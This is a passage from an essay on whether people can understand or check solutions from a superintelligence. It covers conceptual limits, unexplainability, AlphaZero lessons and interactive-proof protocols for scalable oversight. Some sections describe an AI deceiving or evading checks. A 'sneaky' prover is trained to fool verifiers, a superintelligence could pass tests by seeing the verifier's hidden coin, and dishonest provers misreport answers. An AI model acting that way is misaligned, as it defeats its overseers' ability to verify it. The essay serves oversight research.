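However, the ants lack the general language that premise 1 relies on. Nobody can define "fungus" for them in terms of things they already know, whereas people can often extend their language when it falls short. Linguists report that Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, has no words for exact numbers, so nobody can state Fermat's Last Theorem in it as it stands, but a speaker who learned about numbers from another language could add the words. The ant stories show what it would be like if human concepts were hopelessly inadequate, but not that they are.

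Conitzer considers the reply that language and culture might let people keep learning more, so that a superintelligence would never be as far beyond them as people are beyond ants. He finds this fairly plausible, but it requires that nothing important be fundamentally beyond what humans can learn, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. As evidence against it, he mentions that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics, but they manage well without one.

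Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and AI systems form different concepts, and argue that people need new words for the machines' concepts. They concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, which is close to premise 1, but the description might be long and cumbersome. For example, someone with no word for "house" would have to describe one every time she mentioned it, and would find it hard to talk about houseboats.

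Having a word for something doesn't mean understanding it, as Hofweber's "Zorb" showed. Hewitt and colleagues say a new word should refer to something just beyond the learner's current understanding, so that she can grasp it with help. They mention four top grandmasters who learned new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. Those players were among the people best prepared to learn such concepts, and a beginner would probably have got little from the same lessons.

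A concept that took people a long time to discover may still be easy to teach. Wolfram gives the example of universal computation, which was discovered remarkably late but is now fairly simple to explain. He adds that most highly abstract ideas can't be explained without first explaining many other concepts that build on one another. So a superintelligence might have to teach people for years before it could give them a simplified form of some problems. If cognitive closure of the kind McGinn describes exists, even years of teaching would fail for some problems.

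### Statements too long to survey

Premise 2 is correct about storage, since a computer can hold a statement of almost any length. But somebody still has to notice when a sentence on page 12 changes the meaning of one on page 40,000. Wolfram estimates that adults can hold about five to seven items in working memory. Notes help people find the right page again, but don't let them consider all the pages together.

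A complete description may also bring little understanding. Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers have mapped all the wiring in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but that the map was not enough to understand the system in any meaningful way.

One could reply that people already work with texts too long for anyone to know in full. An accountant doesn't memorise the tax code, but she can find the sections that bear on a client's question and ignore the rest. This works because most sections have nothing to do with that client. If every part of a problem affected every other part, a reader would need a summary that somebody else had made by leaving things out, and premise 2 would then depend on premise 3.

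### Who decides what to leave out

A person who simplifies a problem for others can often influence the answer they reach. If the sender of the three 3.4 kg items wants the clerk to accept the parcel, he can round each weight to the nearest kilogram, which gives her a total of 9 kg. A rival who wants her to refuse it can round each weight up, which gives her 12 kg. Both could truthfully tell her how they had rounded.

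In another of Conitzer's memoirs, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them next to the colonies and spear them. Now and then an anteater eats a large number of ants first, which saddens the humans. Conitzer says the ants could not understand what an anteater farm was even if someone tried to explain it.

Suppose the humans had asked the ants for permission with a simplified question that ants could follow, such as "May we kill many more anteaters?" The ants would surely have agreed. The question contains nothing false, but it leaves out the farms that the anteaters come from. The humans might leave them out without meaning to deceive, simply because ants have no concept of a farm.

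People could defend themselves by asking for several simplifications of the same problem. A clerk who saw both 9 kg and 12 kg would realise that the true weight might be above or below the limit, and could ask for the exact figures because she knows that weights have decimals. It is much harder to ask about an omission if you have no idea what sort of thing might be missing, as with the ants and the farms.

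The argument for simplified forms therefore depends most heavily on premise 3. Anyone who understands a problem can leave out some of the detail, but the conclusion is only interesting if the simplified version is easy enough for people to follow and close enough to the original for their answer to be useful. Lagarias's inequality is an example of this for a very deep problem, but nobody has given a general reason why such a version must exist.

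### A simple problem with a long solution

Putting a problem in a perfectly simplified form doesn't guarantee that people will understand its solution. Pupils could state the Riemann Hypothesis in Lagarias's form for 25 years before anyone had a proof. That proof is 17 million lines long and would take about eight years to read at five seconds a line for eight hours a day. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard has noted that no human fully understands it yet.

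Even Alpöge, who steered the work, wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), and some of Claude's technical advances went beyond his command of the mathematics. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand. Alpöge hopes to simplify and explain the argument himself, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For now, a pupil who trusts the computer check and Lagarias's theorem can be confident that no number breaks the limit on its divisors, but neither she nor her teachers can fully explain why.

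## Whether a greater mind could explain its solutions

Mathematicians who want to explain the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are trying to work out why the hypothesis is true. How Claude found the proof is a separate question, about what happened inside a computer. The two are easy to confuse because a human expert often answers both at once by going back over her own reasoning. But readers can understand a mathematician's theorem without knowing that she had her best idea in the bath. A customer whose bank refuses her a loan, by contrast, mainly wants to know how the bank decided, in case it relied on something it should have ignored.

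### Accuracy against simplicity

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent systems will make some decisions that nobody can ever explain properly to people. He defines two kinds of impossibility, each of which applies to certain decisions of an intelligent system:

- Unexplainability means that no explanation of the decision is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible.
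- Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand any 100 per cent accurate explanation of the decision.

Unexplainability and incomprehensibility are nearly the same for human listeners. But Yampolskiy thinks that explaining a decision to another AI system would also be difficult, whereas incomprehensibility concerns only what humans can understand.

His main example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that included all 100 facts and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless. One that mentioned only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

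This dilemma arises for only some applicants. Suppose the network in effect adds up points and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. One applicant loses 60 points for missed payments and a low income, and the other 98 facts could have added at most 40. The bank can give her the short and completely true explanation that those two facts were enough for a refusal, whatever else was in her application. Another applicant loses one point for each of 60 minor facts and gains one for each of the other 40. No short list of facts accounts for his refusal, and the bank could tell him only that many small things counted against him.

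Few explanations are 100 per cent accurate in Yampolskiy's sense. Astronomers explain the tides by the gravity of the moon and the sun, although wind and air pressure also change the height of the water. Yampolskiy accepts that people cannot fully explain many of their own decisions either, such as how they recognise a face. But he seems too quick to treat a simplified explanation as a failure. He compares people who listen to a superintelligence with a small child who asks where babies come from. A child who hears about a seed and an egg, rather than a stork, has learned something true that she can build on later.

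Yampolskiy also suggests that people could not understand any concept that required an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against one another rather than measure how difficult concepts are, and nobody knows which concepts, if any, would require such a score.

### Counting short strings

Yampolskiy also makes a more mathematical argument. He says a useful explanation must be simpler than the whole system that made the decision but keep all the relevant information. He therefore treats explaining as a form of lossless compression, which makes a file smaller but lets a computer recover the original exactly. No method of lossless compression can shorten every file, because there are fewer short strings than long ones.

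There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The number of strings that are at least ten bits shorter, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1.

Each shortened string can stand for only one original, or nobody could recover the original from it. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ strings are at least ten bits shorter than an n-bit string, so any one method can shorten fewer than 1 in 512 of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit strings by that much. Ten bits is barely more than one letter of ordinary text. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions, once encoded as numbers, have no accurate explanation shorter than themselves.

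The counting is correct, but it doesn't show that a useful AI system ever makes such a decision. Most possible strings look random, but the things people want to explain usually don't. Ordinary software can shrink an English novel to less than half its size, although hardly any strings that long can be shortened at all. A superintelligence presumably makes good decisions by finding regularities, and regularities also make compression possible.

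An explanation may not need the random parts of the data. For example, a medical scan contains random specks that no method can compress. If the diagnosis would be the same with different specks, a doctor can leave them out and still explain the diagnosis accurately.

Yampolskiy considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that such a system would sometimes have to reject the best decision. That may be true, but the resulting loss could be anything from negligible to enormous, and a counting argument cannot show how large it is.

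He also argues from Gödel's theorem that decisions can be compared to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and that some true conjectures have no proof. But if a system reached a true conclusion without a proof, it must have relied on something else, such as a pattern across many cases, which it could show people.

### A perfect answer without a reason

Chess endgame tables give perfect answers but explain almost nothing. A table covers every possible position with a small number of pieces left, and gives the result if both sides play perfectly. A computer builds the table backwards, first marking every position in which Black is in checkmate as a win for White. It then marks every position from which White can move to a marked one, and every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to a marked one. It repeats this second step until there is nothing left to mark.

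Programmers in Moscow completed the tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, in 2012. Nobody has a complete table for eight. The longest forced win takes 549 moves with seven pieces and 262 with six, if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

Yampolskiy says a chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A strong player could follow that explanation, but the same kind of explanation for a 549-move win would be too long for anyone to read. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of an earlier record-length win that a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than a beginner.

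This is good evidence for something close to incomprehensibility, but it counts against treating explanation as compression. The seven-piece tables take up about 140 terabytes. A computer could recreate every entry from a few pages of code containing the rules of chess and the procedure for building the tables. That compresses the tables more than a billion times, but someone who reads the code still doesn't know why White should move the rook on move 300.

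Some positions may have a short explanation that nobody has found. Chess players have short explanations for many simpler endings. For example, they can tell whether a king will catch a runaway pawn by imagining a square on the board and checking whether the king can step inside it.

People can also learn to play an ending better without a complete explanation. In the 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook within 50 moves, while a computer defended using a table. He failed, then studied the ending for about two and a half weeks and tried again from a different position. This time he captured the rook on the fiftieth move, though perfect play would have taken only 31.

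### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out a much more hopeful view. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what happens inside it. This would be largely futile if networks relied mostly on concepts that people could never understand, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. They therefore formulate a principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence in a suitable class. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour.

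The principle is so far a conjecture, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for its truth. They also leave it to others to define which intelligences it covers. The principle does not apply to superintelligence if it excludes anything much more capable than people. If it covers every possible mind, it is close to Deutsch's claim that humans can explain anything that can be explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, like Deutsch, allow people plenty of time, memory aids and other tools.

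Yampolskiy's claims and explanatory optimism could both be true, because he requires explanations to be completely accurate, while explanatory optimism requires them to capture only what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it. They cite a saying that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. An explanation precise enough to help engineers steer a system might therefore be too rough to guarantee that the system is safe.

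Even if the weak form is true, it might not be very reassuring. If people could understand 99 per cent of a superintelligence's drug designs, a dangerous design might be among the 1 per cent they could not understand.

Some successes in interpretability support the principle, though only for simple systems. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, which works like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle, a method nobody had taught it. Park points out that the researchers could decode the network only because they already knew the mathematics it was using. The example shows that a machine can arrive at a human concept independently, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a machine arrives at a concept that no human has.

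### Learning from a stronger player

Board games provide better evidence about new concepts, because programs have far outplayed people at them for years. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. AlphaZero produces moves and evaluations but no words, so the researchers looked for its concepts in patterns of internal activity that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it contained information missing from human games.

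The lessons consisted entirely of chess positions. Four of the world's best players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first chose moves in positions that illustrated three or four concepts, with four positions for each. They then saw AlphaZero's choice in each position and some of the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The following scores correspond to the researchers' percentages.

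| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four players improved, although one of them got only one more position right. The study is too small to be strong evidence by itself, and Schut and colleagues describe no control group that took both tests without the lesson. The later positions may have been easier. The players may also have learned only that the answers tended to be surprising, and started looking for surprising moves.

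The grandmasters' comments are more convincing than their scores. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to make Black advance a pawn and drive it away, and only then moved the bishop to the square that the grandmaster had chosen immediately. After seeing the continuations, the grandmaster explained why the advanced pawn was a weakness, a reason AlphaZero had never stated. The same player had found AlphaZero's move in none of the first four positions for that concept, and found it in two of four afterwards.

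The lessons did not convey other ideas, such as giving up material for space and activity. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson but rejected its move in a different position afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples. They also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a more familiar one.

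The study shows that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it doesn't show how much. The researchers discarded concepts that another AI couldn't learn, and their method could only find concepts with a particular simple mathematical form inside the network.

Evidence from Go covers many more players but is less informative about what they understood. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each move with alternatives, generating 58 billion hypothetical game patterns. They found that human decisions may have improved after programs such as AlphaGo surpassed people, and that the improvement was accompanied by more moves that nobody had played before.

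The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a second study, which examined nearly 750,000 moves. It found that professionals made better decisions when they followed strategies that AI suggested.

Neither result shows that the players know why the new moves are good. A professional could memorise the openings a program plays most often and score better when another program evaluated the game. A better test of understanding would be to give players unfamiliar positions in which the usual AI move is a mistake, and see whether they notice. Still, professionals have to play without a program's help, so they have learned to use at least some of what the programs found.

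### Training a system to be easy to follow

Researchers can also train an AI system to write solutions that people find easier to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. They trained three kinds of model on school mathematics problems in repeated rounds. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that it would also accept.

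During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers then gave solutions to people who had limited time to check them. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as its training went on, even though it had learned to write for small verifiers and not for people. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method can also produce explanations that mislead people.

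Training a model only to get the right answers made it more accurate than training it for legibility did, but it also made its solutions harder to follow. This is a small practical example of the sacrifice that Yampolskiy predicted. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, because people can solve school mathematics problems themselves. The researchers also needed known correct answers to train the verifier, and nobody would have those for problems that only a superintelligence could solve.

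Since then, it has become normal for AI models to write out long working before they answer. Whether this helps people understand an answer depends partly on whether the working reflects what the model actually did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the steps inside the model. A solution to a mathematics problem can be correct and easy to follow without being explanatorily faithful, and that may be enough for someone who only wants to know why the answer is right.

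### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of its internal activity a model can report, working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, they found a direction in its internal activity that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They treat activity along a small number of these directions at a time as verbalizable.

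In one experiment, the model was prompted to think of a sport and then name it. It would have answered "Soccer", but when the researchers replaced the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". They then split the model's full internal pattern for each of various concepts into a verbalizable part and the rest. The verbalizable part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. But when they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

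The other 93 per cent or so still affects what the model does. The model could continue a Spanish passage, identify its language, or name a famous author who wrote in that language. When the researchers swapped the verbalizable direction for Spanish with the one for French, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

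A test with line lengths matters even more for explanation. The model could break lines at about the right width when continuing a text, although no number appeared in the verbalizable part of its activity. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear there, and the model correctly answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

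The internal activity that produces a model's behaviour can differ from the activity that produces its account of that behaviour. If a superintelligence worked in a similar way, people would have reason to doubt its description of how it reached a decision, even if it was not trying to deceive them. They could still examine any separate argument it gave for why the decision was right.

People may still be able to understand the other 93 per cent. The line length was available as soon as someone asked for it. The method can also detect only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it misses many that need a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. Researchers can study the rest of the activity with other tools, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, which has no vocabulary.

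Some of the results are encouraging because they suggest that the deliberate reasoning people would most want explained relies heavily on concepts the model can name. When the researchers suppressed the strongest verbalizable activity, the model could still classify the mood of a text or answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that needed several silent steps of reasoning fell, in the most severe version almost to zero. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, which suggests that the model relied partly on the written steps.

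Gurnee and colleagues also used this link to improve a model's behaviour. They trained it to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new concepts from its internal activity. The training was not meant to make the model's explanations clearer, but it suggests that what a model learns to say can change how it reasons. A superintelligence that learned mostly from other machines might not keep its reasoning so close to human words.

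### Results that nobody understands

In a July 2026 essay, Park argues that the United States risks having machines that produce mathematics and too few people who understand it. He calls a proof a product and understanding a capacity. A machine can supply a proof, but only trained people can interpret it, question it and build on it.

Park's main example is a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured an upper limit, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it, using ideas from a distant part of number theory. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and restated it in terms other mathematicians could follow. According to Park, they said human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before the field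 could absorb it.

People clearly came to understand the machine's solution in this case, which supports Park's view that doing so takes expertise. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared six months later, and the experts have made much less progress in understanding it. One obvious difference is its length.

Park is less convincing about why expertise is declining. He reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, and that Harvard cut its overall doctoral intake by more than half. He blames budget cuts, restructuring and a belief that machines make mathematicians unnecessary, but he gives little evidence that the belief played a part. He also dismisses AI tutors along with recorded lectures, arguing that nobody would attempt heart surgery after watching videos of it. But a tutor that sets exercises and corrects mistakes is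 quite different from a video, and the grandmasters seem to have learned something with less help than such a tutor would give.

In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter argues that AI systems may express scientific discoveries in concepts that don't correspond to human ones, especially if the systems mainly communicate with one another. He points out that chess players already trust programs whose moves they cannot fully understand. He wants researchers to build a "translation layer" of AI systems whose job is to explain findings rather than make them.

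Carter claims that people cannot use discoveries they cannot interpret, but his own example of metformin suggests that they can use some they only partly understand. Millions of people have taken the drug for diabetes, though scientists still don't fully know how it works. Doctors prescribe it because trials showed that it helps patients. Carter replies that metformin came out of a long history of human experiments, which may not be true of an AI system's discoveries. Doctors could still run trials of a drug designed by a superintelligence, as long as it told them how to make the drug and what effect to look for.

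Trials take years, however, and nobody could run one for every proposal if AI systems produced millions of them. People would have to choose which to test, and an explanation would help them choose. Knowing why a drug works would also help doctors predict when it might fail, for example in patients with a rare condition who were left out of the trials.

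## Checking a claim without understanding it

Doctors can test a drug in a trial without knowing why it works. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how far this approach works for claims about computation. In their usual setting, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a verifier with far less computing power decides whether to accept it. The prover may lie and may be arbitrarily clever. A good method of checking lets an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness) and makes it very unlikely that any prover can convince the verifier of a false one (soundness).

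### Certificates

The simplest method is for the prover to send a certificate, as it can for any "yes" answer to a problem in NP. The dispatcher's certificate would be a round trip of her 60 addresses that is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, which she can check by adding up the distances. If no such trip existed, every route anyone sent her would fail this check, so she can accept one that passes without knowing who found it or whether they are honest.

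Some "no" answers have certificates too. To convince the dispatcher that no round trip is shorter than 912 kilometres, the system could give her a number for each address, such that no two numbers add up to more than the distance between their addresses. Each address is at one end of two of the trip's 60 legs, so the trip must be at least twice as long as the sum of the 60 numbers. If they add up to 456, no trip can be shorter than 912 kilometres. She could check all 1,770 pairs immediately with a spreadsheet. For most sets of addresses, though, even the best possible numbers add up to less than half the length of the shortest trip. Mathematicians have more elaborate certificates that work more often, but know of none that always works and always stays short.

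### Telling two graphs apart

A verifier can do more if she can ask questions that the prover cannot predict. In an interactive proof, a limited verifier asks an untrusted prover such questions and accepts a false claim only with small probability.

The classic example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the dots of one can give exactly the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by sending the relabelling. Showing that they differ means ruling out every relabelling, and two graphs with 60 dots have about 8 × 10⁸¹ of those. Nobody knows of a short proof that works for every such pair. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way around this problem.

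1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to name the graph she started from.

If the graphs differ, a powerful prover can always work out which one the verifier shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited ability can only guess. A cheating prover survives one round half the time and 20 rounds about once in a million.

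Ordinary software can tell most pairs of graphs apart in practice, so people rarely need this protocol. But the idea also works for verifiers who lack an ability. Suppose a colour-blind woman doubts her friend's claim that two balls have different colours. She can hold them behind her back, swap them or not according to a coin flip, and ask him whether she swapped them. After 20 correct answers in a row, she can be almost certain that he sees a difference. She does not learn what the difference is, and he may be relying on a scratch rather than colour. A mind with McGinn's kind of cognitive closure could use the same method to confirm that another mind detects something the first has no concept of.

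The method also depends on keeping the coin secret. A superintelligence that could see the coin through a camera, or predict the verifier's random number generator, would pass every round whether or not the graphs differed.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the sum-check protocol a few years later. In this protocol, the verifier doesn't need to keep its random numbers secret, but it tells the prover each one only after the prover has committed to an answer.

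In a small example, the prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = x + y + xy add up to 5 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, so anyone could confirm the claim by adding them. With 60 variables there would be more than 10¹⁸ cases, and the verifier would need a shortcut. The protocol lets her replace the variables with random numbers one at a time.

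She first asks for the sum with X left open. The prover adds g(X, 0), which is X, to g(X, 1), which is 2X + 1, and sends the result, 3X + 1. She checks that this formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total of 5. Then she picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10. The formula gives 31 there, so the prover has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) and g(10, 1) add up to 31. It sends a formula for g(10, Y), which is 11Y + 10. She checks that formula in the same way and picks another random number, say 7. The formula gives 87, which matches the value of g(10, 7) she works out for herself.

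The table compares this exchange with one in which a dishonest prover claims that the total is 6.

| Step | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 5 | 6 |
| Formula with x left open | 3X + 1 | 4X + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Value at 10 | 31 | 41 |
| Formula with y left open | 11Y + 10 | 21Y + 10 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 21 = 31 | 10 + 31 = 41 |
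| Value at 7 | 87 | 56 |
| The verifier's own value for g(10, 7) | 87, so she accepts | 87, so she rejects |

The dishonest prover cannot send 3X + 1, because its values would add up to 5. It has to send a different straight line, since g contains no squares or higher powers and the verifier rejects any other kind of formula. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 numbers the verifier can pick. Unless the verifier picks that number, the prover must defend another false claim in the second round, where it again has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent.

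A larger prime makes the risk negligible. With 60 variables, none raised to more than the third power, and arithmetic modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the verifier accepts a false claim less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts while reading only 60 short formulas.

Many logical claims can be written as sums like this. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula x + y − xy equals 1 when at least one of x and y is true and 0 when neither is, so it represents "x or y". Adding up the values of a longer formula over every combination of 0s and 1s counts the ways to make it true, so a total of 0 means there are none. The prime has to be larger than the number of combinations, or a nonzero total could leave a remainder of 0. A prover can therefore support a "no" answer to any problem in NP, and the dispatcher could in principle confirm that no route is shorter than 912 kilometres.

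### Which claims a single prover can prove

IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a prover can establish by an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. In 1990 Adi Shamir extended the sum-check idea to prove that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A single untrusted prover can therefore convince a limited verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE.

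Shamir's method can check the claim that White can force a win in generalised chess, on a board of any size, as long as the rules limit the number of moves to a polynomial in the size of the board. Without a limit, games could be exponentially long and the problem probably falls outside PSPACE. The claim means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on until checkmate. The method handles "for every" with products, because a product of 0s and 1s equals 1 only if every factor does. Repeated multiplication quickly produces very high powers, so the protocol includes extra rounds to reduce them.

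As noted earlier, a complete winning strategy for 20 turns contains about 3.5 × 10²⁹ lines of play. The verifier in Shamir's protocol exchanges formulas and random numbers with the prover without reading any of these lines, and the length of the exchange grows only polynomially with the size of the board. At the end she can be almost certain that White wins without knowing what White's first move should be.

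The equation also means that a polynomial-time verifier cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, such as the halting problem, through any exchange with a single prover.

The prover's workload is a more practical limit. To find the first formula in a sum with 60 variables, an honest prover using the obvious method adds up more than 10¹⁸ terms, which would take about 37 years at a billion terms a second. Shamir's theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, which a superintelligence would not have. It might find the shortest route by a clever method and still be unable to carry out the protocol that would convince the dispatcher.

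In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced doubly efficient interactive proofs. The prover does only polynomially more work than the computation needs, and the verifier does much less work than the computation needs. Their method works best for computations that many processors could carry out in parallel. It applies only when people can specify the computation they want done, so it would not help them check a conclusion that a system reached by a method nobody could write down.

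### When the computation depends on human judgement

Oversight of AI systems often involves questions that no formula can settle, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. Computer scientists model an outside source of answers, such as a lawyer or a database, as an oracle, which a computation can consult without seeing how it works. A theorem relativizes if it stays true whichever oracle the computation may consult. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, so it fails for some oracles.

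In the worked example, the verifier had to calculate g(10, 7), although x and y originally stood only for true or false. She could do this because she had the formula for g. Suppose g were instead a lawyer's opinion about a contract, where each input is 1 if the contract includes a particular clause and 0 if it doesn't. She could ask the lawyer about the case (1, 0), but a question about (10, 7) would have no meaning, so the lawyer could not answer it.

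No other method can close this gap completely. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that other researchers have proved that no interactive proof works for all computations with an oracle. If the result depends on all the oracle's answers, the verifier would have to check every one. For example, if one of a contract's 1,000 passages is unacceptable, a verifier who reads 50 at random would find it only 5 per cent of the time.

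One response is debate, in which two powerful systems argue for opposing answers, but this usually requires one of them to be truthful. To avoid that assumption, Chen and colleagues restrict the computation. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If a prover claims a wrong output for a robust computation, more than a fraction ε of the answers the claim relies on must be wrong, and the verifier can find a wrong one by sampling. When ε is 1 per cent, 459 random samples have a less than 1 per cent chance of missing every wrong answer, whether the computation used a million of the oracle's answers or a billion.

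The prover could also cheat about which questions came up in the computation. This is especially hard to catch when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the verifier does not have time to work out every question herself. Chen and colleagues make the prover start by sending checksums, which are short summaries of all the questions and answers, and then prove in stages that the details it reveals match the checksums.

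Chen and colleagues also consider oracles that are low-degree polynomials, so a question like (10, 7) does have an answer. Programmers can convert any database into this form, and the verifier then needs to consult it only once. Nobody knows how to convert a human source, such as a lawyer's judgment, into this form. Chen and colleagues call this protocol a first step towards sources that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

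The robustness assumption excludes some of the most important questions. Chen and colleagues give the example of checking that every passage in a long contract is correct. A single bad passage changes the answer, so the check is not robust. They suggest asking several people about the same point and taking the majority answer. This protects against individual judges' mistakes, but it barely helps against a dishonest prover. If ten people judged each of 1,000 passages, the prover could hide one bad passage by misreporting six of the 10,000 answers. The verifier would need more than 3,000 samples to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one of the six, so reading all 1,000 passages would be quicker.

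Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use the ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later. The prover first works out a complete record of the computation, including every answer from the oracle, but doesn't send it. The verifier asks about one small part of the record, rewinds the prover to the moment before the question, and asks about another part. Because the prover has no memory of the earlier question, it can't adjust its later answers to fit, and it can do no better than if it had written down the whole record in advance. An encoding of the record lets the verifier test it by looking at only a few places.

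A single run accepts a wrong output at most a third of the time, so the chance that 20 independent runs all accept it is less than one in a billion. Guan and colleagues' method needs no cryptography, which they see as an advantage because recent AI results, still under review, may undermine some of the assumptions that cryptographers rely on. In the following table, which leaves out smaller factors, d is the number of successive stages in which questions depend on earlier answers.

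| Protocol | What it assumes | Questions to the oracle | The verifier's other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | The computation is robust | About d/ε | Still grows with the number of questions in the whole computation |
| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | The computation is robust and the prover cannot break the cryptography | About 1/ε | Grows with the length of the input and 1/ε |
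| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial and the prover cannot break the cryptography | 1 | Grows with the length of the input |
| Guan and colleagues | The computation is robust and the prover remembers nothing after a rewind | About 1/ε | Grows with the length of the input and output and 1/ε, after one reading of the whole computation |

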